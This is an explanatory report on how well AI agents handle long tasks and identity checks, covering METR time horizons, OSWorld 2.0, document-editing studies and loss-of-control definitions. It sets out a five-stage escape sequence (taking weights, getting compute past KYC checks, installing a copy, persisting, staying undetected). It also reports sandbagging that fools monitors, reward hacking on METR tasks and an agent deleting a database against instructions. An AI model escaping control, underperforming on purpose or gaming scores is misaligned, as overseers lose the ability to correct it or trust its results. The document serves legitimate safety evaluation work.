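# How capable current AI agents are at long-horizon tasks and identity verification

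## Agents, long tasks, identity checks and loss of control

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, open web pages, edit files and send messages. The model itself is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Since about 2023, companies, government institutes and non-profit groups have measured how much work agents can finish without help. The interest is partly commercial and partly about safety. An agent that could carry out a long plan alone, and could open accounts and pay for computers under a false identity, would have some of what it needs to operate beyond anyone's control.

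### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". The model receives a task and a list of tools as text, then writes a request, for instance to run a program. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing its next request. This continues until the model marks the task as finished or the run hits a limit on time or money.

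An agent's scaffold is everything in it except the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* divides an agent into a log of everything that has happened so far, a loop that calls the model and passes on its requests, and a sandbox where the model runs code and edits files.

The scaffold can change a test result considerably. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared minimal scaffolds with the best ones from outside developers. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate on a software benchmark by almost 40% in late 2024, when the gap was widest. Two weeks of concentrated work on one model's scaffold added nearly ten percentage points on a set of AISI's cyber tasks. A score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and a low score may mean only that the evaluators put little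 effort into drawing out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation.

### Why many steps are harder than one

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single error ruins the whole. Its chance of finishing t steps is then p multiplied by itself t times. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to give the number of steps H at which the chance of success has fallen to some rate s:

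H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. Raising accuracy to 99.9% extends that to about 693 steps, so an improvement that looks small on a test of single steps lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never repairs an error. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary in which every word had a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. When the models had to answer without first reasoning in writing, even the best model's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns.

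Part of the decline came from the growing length of the text. To isolate another cause, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors they inserted, the further accuracy at turn 100 dropped. This also happened with larger models, but not with models trained to reason in writing before they answer. A separate test measured how many steps a model could execute in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 executed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 executed 432. These results are for 2025 models on a toy problem, and Sinha and colleagues call improvement on it necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world.

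It is not sufficient partly because real mistakes stay in the work. The planted-error experiment scored each turn on whether the model correctly updated the total it started from, even if that total was already wrong. An agent that writes a faulty file and then builds on it flawlessly still delivers a faulty product, unless it notices the fault and goes back to fix it.

Agents often fail to catch their mistakes in time. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used language models as judges to classify 6,967 mistakes from failed runs in software engineering and computer use. In the first third of a run, 58% of the mistakes were new. In the last third, only 39% were new, and the rest followed from earlier errors. In about 43% of the failed runs, the trouble built up gradually rather than starting with one identifiable mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*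 (2026) found that in 72% of failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure occurred. In 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all failures, no agent acted on that evidence. Both papers' figures cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often agents catch a mistake in time and go on to succeed.

The agent also has to remember what it has done. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and Anthropic's engineers report that recall gets worse as the window fills. Hours of work can overflow it. A scaffold can then summarise the record and start a new window from the summary, have the model keep notes in a file, or give parts of the work to other agents that return short reports. Summaries and reports leave out details, and Anthropic points out that it is hard to know in advance which ones a later step will need.

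Such weaknesses can disappear from one model to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so Anthropic's engineers added resets to the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the resets became useless.

### Task length in human time

Counting steps works for keeping a running total but works badly for most other tasks, where nobody agrees on what one step is. Evaluators mostly measure how long a skilled person needs for the task instead. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, hires specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then averages the times of the successful attempts, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A model's time horizon is the length of task,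 measured in human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and look up less. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. The people METR hires start each task without knowing the project, so a two-hour task takes two hours for a new employee or a freelancer, and possibly much less for someone who already knows the project.

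A time horizon also applies only to the kind of task used to measure it. In METR (2026), one of the original time-horizon study's main authors estimated that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceive screens poorly, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. Proving your identity to a bank usually takes minutes, so we can infer almost nothing from a model's horizon on software tasks about whether an agent could do it.

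In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent's risk of failing is constant per minute of human time, like a radioactive atom's risk of decaying. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, and the 80% horizon should be about a third as long. Ord has since abandoned this view. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his later conclusion that the risk declines as a task goes on, but argues that the data cannot establish that either. Tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and an agent soon fails on the harder ones. The tasks it still solves at long durations are those on which it rarely fails, so the combined curve flattens out even if the risk within each task never changes.

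METR's own results show how large such differences are. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the mixed ones. An agent that can keep trying will therefore eventually get through a long plan if its failures are random slips, but not if the plan includes a step it cannot do.

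### Person, identity, trust

The obstacles that online services put in the way of automated customers test for different things, though discussions of AI agents often treat them as one barrier.

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle or behavioural test, such as picking out pictures or moving a pointer, used to check whether a visitor is human. It does not establish who the visitor is.

Banks and other financial services must verify a customer's identity before they open an account, through what is called a know-your-customer (KYC) check. Some other businesses choose to do the same. The business or its verification provider usually examines an identity document for signs of forgery, compares the face on it with a picture or video of the applicant, and runs a liveness check, which tests whether that applicant's face belongs to someone present at the camera. It may also look up the applicant's details in databases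 and consider signals from their device and behaviour.

People on a forum or a software project decide whether to trust a newcomer largely by reputation, which depends on how old the account is, what it has contributed and who vouches for it. An agent might build a reputation through a persona, an invented identity with a name and a history but no verified person behind it.

Passing one test of identity or trust does not imply passing another. A persona can earn trust for years without anyone asking for a passport, and a fraudster can hold a genuine one. An agent's success at solving a CAPTCHA is no evidence that it can pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and a forged document that fools one piece of software has passed only one layer of a check that may have five.

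### What counts as losing control

Definitions of loss of control differ in how severe a scenario must be. The International AI Safety Report defines it as scenarios in which nobody controls one or more AI systems any longer and people have "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models describes it as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, point out that the European wording arguably covers things that have already happened, such as a coding system wiping a company's database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The International AI Safety Report's definition does not cover such incidents, because people easily regained control.

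Stix and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, propose three grades:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction.

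They place events by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). About $1.4 billion of economic damage separates the deviation grade from the bounded grade, a threshold taken from a 2011 United States risk assessment and adjusted for inflation. They reviewed 130 works and could extract only 12 scenarios concrete enough to estimate the economic damage.

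The grades are useful for distinguishing a deleted database from a catastrophe, but they fit one case badly. Because persistence is hard to price, Stix and colleagues used the same damage estimate for both measures. An agent that copied itself to computers nobody could find, and then did very little, would score low on damage but be very hard to stop. The grades would class this as a deviation, even though it is a loss of control in the ordinary sense of the words.

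That case is the one that tests of self-replication have in view. The sequence of actions behind it has roughly these stages:

1. Obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and without which there is nothing to copy.
2. Obtain money or computing power. KYC checks can stand in the way here.
3. Install a working copy on another computer.
4. Persist, by keeping access to that computer when people try to remove the copy.
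5. Stay undetected, which applies to the other four stages as much as to what follows them.

AISI likewise writes that a system replicating itself in the real world would have to complete several actions in a row without detection. An agent with a 60% chance of completing each of five stages would complete all five about 8% of the time if the stages were independent. They probably aren't, and a failure that alerts a defender may also prevent another attempt.

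Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, so the list is not settled theory. An AI system also might not need to escape to do great harm if its owners had already given it the resources and permissions to do so.

### Can it, and would it?

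Most tests measure whether an agent can complete a stage (capability), not whether it would try to without being told (propensity). Evaluators instruct the model to copy itself or get past a check, and record how far it gets. A high score therefore shows what the model could do if a person gave that order or if it came to pursue the aim by itself, but not how likely either is.

A low score may not mean that a model lacks the ability being tested. AISI found that some models can deliberately underperform when prompted to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. It had not seen any model released up to October 2025 spontaneously do this or try to replicate itself. That is mildly reassuring about those models, but they also struggled with the later stages of replication even in simplified tests, so their record is a weak guide to what more capable models would do.

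Evidence about propensity is harder to interpret. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven warning signs, including the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and says that all seven have appeared across experiments, academic research and systems in use. Its scale of warning levels ranks behaviour seen only in research below incidents in ordinary operation. This ranking seems right, because an experimenter can design a situation in which misbehaviour is the obvious choice.

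Stix and colleagues consider capability and propensity too poorly understood to build policy on, so they look at what a system has access to and what its operators allow it to do. These conditions matter just as much when interpreting a test. The agent may have been given the weights at the start or had to find them. The bank it faced may have been real or a mock-up, someone may or may not have been watching, and the agent may have had one attempt or a hundred. The question is which of the five stages agents can now complete, and under which of these conditions.

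## METR's measurements of how long a task agents can complete

Several of the five stages consist largely of software work, such as finding files, installing programs and keeping them running. METR's time horizons are the most widely cited measurement of how long a software task an agent can complete alone. They are only indirect evidence about an agent's ability to escape.

### How METR builds the test

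*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, combined three sets of tasks. RE-Bench contains research problems in machine learning. HCAST is a broader collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The third set is 66 shorter tasks written for the study. The tasks take people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). One task that takes about eight hours is to speed up a Python program by moving its calculations to a graphics processor.

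METR wants tasks that someone new to the project can start from written instructions and that a program can score. The steps of a long task must also build on one another. METR's example is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, the current version of the suite. It has 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous version. METR re-measured 14 models on the new suite, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error.

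METR generally gives the people it hires to set the human times the same instructions and tools as the agents. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives a single very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked. It has measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks.

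Before testing an agent, METR tries the model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses a scaffold and fixes faults unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set, with limits on time and the amount of text. For the earlier suite, Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes about eight runs per task. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several people review those runs and correct the scores. They also check whether the text limit stopped the agent early. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

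### The curve and its slope

METR now has a long list of successes and failures, each attached to a human time. It fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

P is the predicted chance of success, t the task's human time, h the 50% horizon and b the slope. Fitting the formula means finding the h and b that best match the recorded successes and failures. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and P is exactly one half. Because the formula uses base-2 logarithms, it counts every doubling of human time equally, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

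When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, on its original suite, it put the 50% horizon at 289 minutes and the 80% horizon at 27 minutes. These two numbers are enough to recover the slope. At 80% the odds of success are four to one, so b times the number of doublings between 27 and 289 minutes has to equal the natural logarithm of 4:

b = ln 4 / log2(289/27) = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.41

With that slope, the curve predicts about 92% success on a four-minute task and about 43% on an eight-hour one. Making the task 120 times as long cuts the chance of success by only about half.

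Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. An agent can therefore still succeed fairly often on tasks well beyond its horizon, but shortening tasks improves reliability only slowly. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% requires tasks less than a tenth as long, and reaching 90% requires cutting the length by another factor of four, to just under seven minutes. The curve reaches 99% at about seven seconds. It also gives a 10% chance of success on a task of about 200 hours, but that estimate is not very trustworthy because the task is far longer than almost anything METR has tested.

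If b were 1.39, the 80% horizon would be half the 50% horizon. Under the constant risk of failure per minute that Ord once proposed, it would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The real gap is wider because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, as GPT-5's results showed. Much of the 8% failure rate on four-minute tasks could therefore come from particular tasks the agent can't do, rather than from occasional slips on tasks it can.

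This also limits how far we can use the curve to predict the success of a plan with many parts. Twenty independent four-minute tasks, at 92% each, would all succeed about a fifth of the time, but the same curve predicts about 68% for a single 80-minute task. Multiplying the success rates of the parts within one task would greatly underestimate the agent's chance of completing it, because the parts tend to be easy or hard together and the agent can go back and repair an early mistake. The stages of an escape are different kinds of work against different defences, so multiplying may be more accurate there.

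METR has since changed the suite and part of the analysis. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon barely changed and is now about 4.9 hours, but its 80% horizon rose from 27 to about 49 minutes. These two horizons imply a slope of about 0.54, which would put the model's 99% horizon at around 45 seconds, nearly seven times its earlier value. The further a success rate lies from 50%, the more the horizon depends on the exact slope.

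The assumption that all doublings are alike is also doubtful. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, using a flexible curve instead of METR's straight line to relate difficulty to the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems. Elsewhere the straight line fitted well. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The predicted difference between Claude Opus 4.5's success on four-minute tasks and on 27-minute tasks is also probably too large, since both lengths fall in the flat part of the curve.

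### Levels by model

On the original suite, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about two hours and 17 minutes that August. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the later values on the current suite, from METR's data file as it stood on 6 October 2026:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 95% interval at 50% | 95% interval at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
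| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 h | 49 min | 2.7–10.4 h | 21–105 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 h | 66 min | 3.3–13.6 h | 32–132 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 h | 70 min | 5.3–60.6 h | 27–170 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 h | 90 min | 3.9–11.6 h | 52–159 min |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 h | 54 min | 3.1–12.8 h | 24–109 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 h | 3.1 h | 8.5–55.1 h | 1.6–6.7 h |

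METR describes the last 50% value only as "at least 16 hours". It gets the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the results, fitting a curve to each and measuring how much the estimates vary.

The ranking of the models depends on the success rate used. Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% horizon but a shorter 80% horizon, so in early 2026 its longer 50% horizon was no reason to prefer it for unsupervised one-hour tasks. The confidence intervals overlap so much that neither ranking is reliable. However, they slightly overstate the uncertainty in comparisons between models, because all the models face the same tasks and an unlucky selection of tasks tends to shift their horizons in the same direction.

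Mythos Preview's advance over Claude Opus 4.6 is clearer at an 80% success rate than at 50%. Its 80% horizon is more than two and a half times as long as Claude Opus 4.6's, and the suite has many more tasks around that length than around Mythos Preview's 50% horizon. The confidence interval for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon extends below Claude Opus 4.6's central estimate.

Some of the models inside companies were further ahead than these public ones. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers mid-February to mid-March 2026, judged that the best internal models probably had 50% horizons of 16 hours or more and 80% horizons of three to four hours, as Metavert reports. The best public models at the time had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half.

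### Where the suite runs out

Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs some tasks that the agent usually completes and some that it usually fails. Once an agent completes nearly everything, its results fit a horizon of 20 hours about as well as one of 50 hours. Running each of the five longest tasks six times gives 30 results, but these contain little more information than five would, because an agent often gets the same result each time it attempts a given task.

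Lee (2026) raised this problem in April in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, after the suite could not pin down an upper limit for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the figure of about 12 hours literally. The suite has few long tasks, and human completion times are more often guessed for these than for shorter tasks.

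Choices in the analysis also matter more near the ceiling, where the data constrain the fitted curve less than they do in the middle of the range. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages the curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but changed those of older models less (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

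In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The data file that Metavert read in October had no time horizon for any newer leading model, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

METR extended its evaluations in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present results for public models on work relevant to AI research, and warn in the full title that such capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says the update includes tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended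 ones. Longer tasks should make high horizons measurable again. Values from a new suite may not be comparable with those in the table above, since earlier revisions moved Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon from 27 minutes to 49.

### When the model cheats

Longer tasks won't improve the estimate if agents exploit weaknesses in the automated scoring instead of doing the work, which evaluators call reward hacking. It is most common on long tasks, where it distorts the estimate most. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had been scored as successes, according to its Frontier Risk Report.

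With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating overwhelmed the measurement. In June 2026 METR reported three values for its 50% horizon, which Metavert lists:

- about 11.3 hours if a run with cheating counts as a failure
- about 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out
- more than 270 hours if they count as successes

METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. The model is slightly below Claude Opus 4.6 on the lowest one, and the highest is at least 24 times the lowest.

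An agent that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the run as a failure probably makes the horizon too short. Leaving such runs out avoids bias only if the agent cheats equally often on tasks it could and could not do. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, METR would be discarding failures, and the horizon would be too long. Counting the runs as successes credits the agent with tasks it has not been shown to complete honestly. The estimates of 71 and 270 hours are also so much longer than most tasks in the suite that they would be unreliable even if the agent had never cheated.

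The low value seems the safest of the three for judging whether an agent can do long technical work, provided we read it as a cautious estimate and not an upper limit. But it leaves out an ability that matters for loss of control, because an agent that defeats a scoring program has found a way around a restriction that people put there. Doing this in a test, where a failed attempt has few consequences for the agent, is much easier than getting around a defender who can shut it down.

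### Are the tasks too clean?

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or threaten anyone, because its tasks are contrived. METR's own account of how the tasks differ from real work lends him some support. A program has to be able to score them, which leaves little room for open-ended problems or judgement. The agent neither cooperates nor competes with other agents. Few of the tasks require it to economise on a limited resource, and very few penalise a single mistake heavily.

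METR accepts most of this. Its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later work found that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of using an automatic score. METR therefore says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work. In its defence, it points to similar exponential trends in other kinds of task, though at very different absolute levels. Those trends support using horizons to track change over time, but not reading a 12-hour horizon as a working day and a half.

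The November results support Witkin's view on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its own researchers scored the designs and found none useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they kept improving at coding and similar work, where a program can check the answer.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents handling much shorter tasks than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded in October on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. A curve through Mythos Preview's two horizons would predict about 70% on a six-hour METR task. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's agents use different models and OpenAI estimated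 how long the tasks would take people. Its researchers also know their own projects, so outsiders like those METR hires would need longer for the same tasks. These differences could explain part of the gap, but I don't expect them to explain all of it, given METR's own findings on messy tasks.

The objection applies more strongly to some of the five stages than to others. Installing a program on another computer is fairly similar to a METR task, since the instructions can be precise and success is easy to check by seeing whether the program runs. Staying undetected involves nearly all the features that METR says its suite lacks: an opponent who reacts, limited resources and heavy punishment for a single mistake. A long time horizon is therefore decent evidence that an agent can install a program on another computer, but poor evidence that it can stay undetected.

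### Are the human times right?

Witkin also objects that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of people. If those people were unusually slow, METR would overestimate the length of every task, and therefore every time horizon.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), estimates how much errors in the human times could matter. METR treats each human time as exactly known, even where it depends on a few attempts or on an estimate. Adding that uncertainty widened the margins of error on the horizons by only 14%. An error affecting all the tasks in the same direction would be more serious. If it were as large as the usual difference between one person and another, it would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Mythos Preview's 17.4-hour horizon could then be anything from about 7.5 to 40 hours, even without any other source of error. The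 estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that scales all horizons equally doesn't change their growth rate.

METR estimates how long a task takes people from successful attempts alone, which probably makes its horizons too short. People who gave up on a task would presumably have needed longer than those who finished it, so leaving them out makes the task look quicker than it was. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, the horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

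METR points to an error in the opposite direction, since its newcomers to each project probably take longer than experts do in their everyday work. The two corrections don't simply cancel, because including failed attempts gives a better estimate of how long a newcomer takes, while METR's caution is about someone who already knows the code. An agent that has just arrived on an unfamiliar computer is in the newcomer's position, so the newcomer's time is more useful for assessing loss of control.

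If METR tended to give its harder tasks to more skilled people, the longest tasks would look shorter than they should. That could distort both the agents' measured time horizons and the rate at which they grow. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check whether this happened.

### Is 50% the right bar?

Critics often ask why METR doesn't report the length of task that an agent completes 99% of the time, since few employers would keep a worker who failed half the time. METR answers that measuring this would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. A few faulty tasks would also spoil the result. If two in a hundred were impossible because of an error in the instructions, even a perfect agent would score 98%. METR adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown similarly, and it expects stricter horizons to do so too.

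The reply is a convincing defence of using the 50% horizon to track progress, because the data determine the curve best at that point. But it doesn't help someone who needs a reliable agent. If the trends stay parallel, the 80% horizon will remain a fraction of the 50% horizon however good the models become. For the models in the table, it is between a tenth and a quarter as long.

The success rate that matters for loss of control depends on the consequences of failure. An agent that has to avoid detection at every step may get only one attempt, so even 80% is a low standard. If an agent can fail unnoticed and start again, 50% may be stricter than necessary, because a 10% chance of success per attempt gives about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, provided the attempts are independent. METR's six runs per task can show whether an agent sometimes succeeds at a task it usually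 fails, but they don't include a defender who learns from the first attempt.

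## Long tasks in computer use, document editing and research

METR measures time horizons on software work, which an agent can mostly do by typing commands. An agent acting on its own would also have to use websites built for people, keep its records accurate for days and tell whether its plan was working. Three studies from 2026 tested similar abilities, and in all three, agents did worse than their software time horizons would suggest.

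### Office work on a desktop

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) contains 108 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse clicks, keystrokes and code. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on the verified version of the original benchmark.

In one of the new tasks, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read the company's rules, find receipts in an email account and charges on a bank's website, and take the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email may change the claim halfway through. If the evidence conflicts, the agent can ask a simulated user, a second language model that has been given certain facts about the task. The researchers host the bank's website and 30 others themselves, so the agents don't face the defences that real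 sites use against automated visitors.

Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and programs test most of them by inspecting the final files and records. Epoch AI charts full completion, which requires the agent to pass every checkpoint. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed.

Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest reasoning setting, did best of the seven models. It fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, so it earned about 43% of the credit, on average, on the tasks it failed to complete. It cost about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% at about a third of the cost. GPT-5.5 did no better with 500 steps than with 150, so running out of steps was not its main problem.

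GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the desktop tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take longer than 163 minutes. If we could calculate a 50% horizon for these tasks, it would be well under 45 minutes. By comparison, METR estimated that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks.

Such a horizon might not mean much, though, because the models often struggled with short tasks too. Among tasks that take people less than half an hour, the average partial score across five models was below 30% on 44% of tasks and above 70% on only 11%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the relation between task length and success seen in software tasks applies only partly to computer use.

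The agents could click and write code well enough, but they failed mostly because they lost track of what the task required. In a purchasing task, chat messages changed the spending rules while the agent was working, but it kept following the old ones. In a visa application, weaker agents submitted an incomplete form instead of asking the user for the missing financial evidence. Error recovery and repair made up no more than 7% of any model's activity.

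### OpenAI's 72.6% and newer scores

OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a partial score of 72.6% for the model on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 54.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. The 20.6% figure for Claude Opus 4.8 is the share of tasks it completed in full, so it is not comparable with the 72.6%.

Even those two are not strictly comparable. OpenAI used the benchmark's August release and ran only the tasks that work without internet access. According to Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, the August release changed both tasks and grading. On the same offline tasks, the benchmark's creators measured a partial score of 70.2% for Claude Opus 5, which puts Astra 2.4 percentage points ahead.

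OpenAI's announcement doesn't include a full-completion score. Other systems with partial scores near 73% completed about 28% to 36% of the tasks, so Astra probably completed around a third. This is a rough guess because the offline tasks may be easier or harder than the full set.

Several organisations have published newer full-completion scores. Snorkel AI, a partner in the *OSWorld 2.0* project, had Claude Opus 5 at the top of its leaderboard in late November with 44.3%. The leaderboard also lists the same model at the same effort setting with 31.4%, without explaining the difference. Vellum, a software vendor, reports 39.6% for Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic's own tests, along with 41.7% for the newer Claude Fable 5.1.

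| System | Full completion | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release, tested by the benchmark's authors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Tested by a project partner |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Tested by its developer |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Tested by a project partner |
| Claude Opus 5 (other listing) | 44.3% | 77.7% | Reason for the difference not stated |
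| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | August release, tested by Meta |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release, with tasks and grading modified by Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | August release, offline tasks only |

The progress since June is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Even the lower of the two Claude Opus 5 scores in the table is about 50% higher than the best score in the original study. Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.8 gave a partial score of 55.7%, close to the benchmark authors' 54.8%, so a more generous test is unlikely to explain most of Opus 5's lead. The highest score in the table still leaves more than half of the tasks unfinished.

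### Twenty edits to a document

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville measured damage to documents as it accumulated, because a final score can't show when a file went wrong. They collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation, and paired each editing instruction with another that should undo it. For example, a model first splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original accounts.

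Each test consisted of ten such round trips, or 20 edits. The model started every edit in a new session, with the current documents and some irrelevant ones as input. After each round trip, a program written for that field compared the result with the original. In a recipe, for example, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score considerably, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg does not lower it.

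All 19 models damaged the documents they edited. After 20 edits, the three best models had average scores of 80.9% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 73.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 71.5% (GPT-5.4). Their average loss was about 25%, compared with about 50% across all 19 models.

Most of the damage came from a small number of round trips, although the averages look like a steady decline. Most round trips by the stronger models did little or no damage. Those that lost at least ten percentage points accounted for about 80% of the total loss, and about half of Claude Opus 4.6's runs had at least one of them. Someone who found no errors in its first few edits could easily miss the one that ruined the file. The damage was also hard to spot because the best models tended to leave wrong content in place, while weaker ones more often deleted content.

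GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% after the first round trip and 71.5% after ten. If it had lost the same proportion each time, it would have scored about 56% after ten, so its losses slowed, perhaps because some documents are easier to preserve than others. But the losses continued, and its score was below 60% after 100 edits.

The type and length of the document made a large difference. On Python programs, 17 of the 19 models lost almost nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, lost almost nothing in only 11 of the 52 fields. GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) but only 59.9% of documents ten times as long.

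Laban and colleagues gave four models a basic scaffold for reading and writing files and running code, and all four did slightly worse than without it. GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The researchers had expected that tools might help, since an agent can change one line with a program instead of rewriting the whole file. A better scaffold might still help, for example by requiring the agent to keep a copy of the original and compare the two versions after each edit. The newest models in the study date from early 2026, so its figures probably understate what current models can do.

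### Unpublished research questions

A program can't check research by comparing the result with an original, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used reviewers who had already worked on the same problem. They gave an agent one question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

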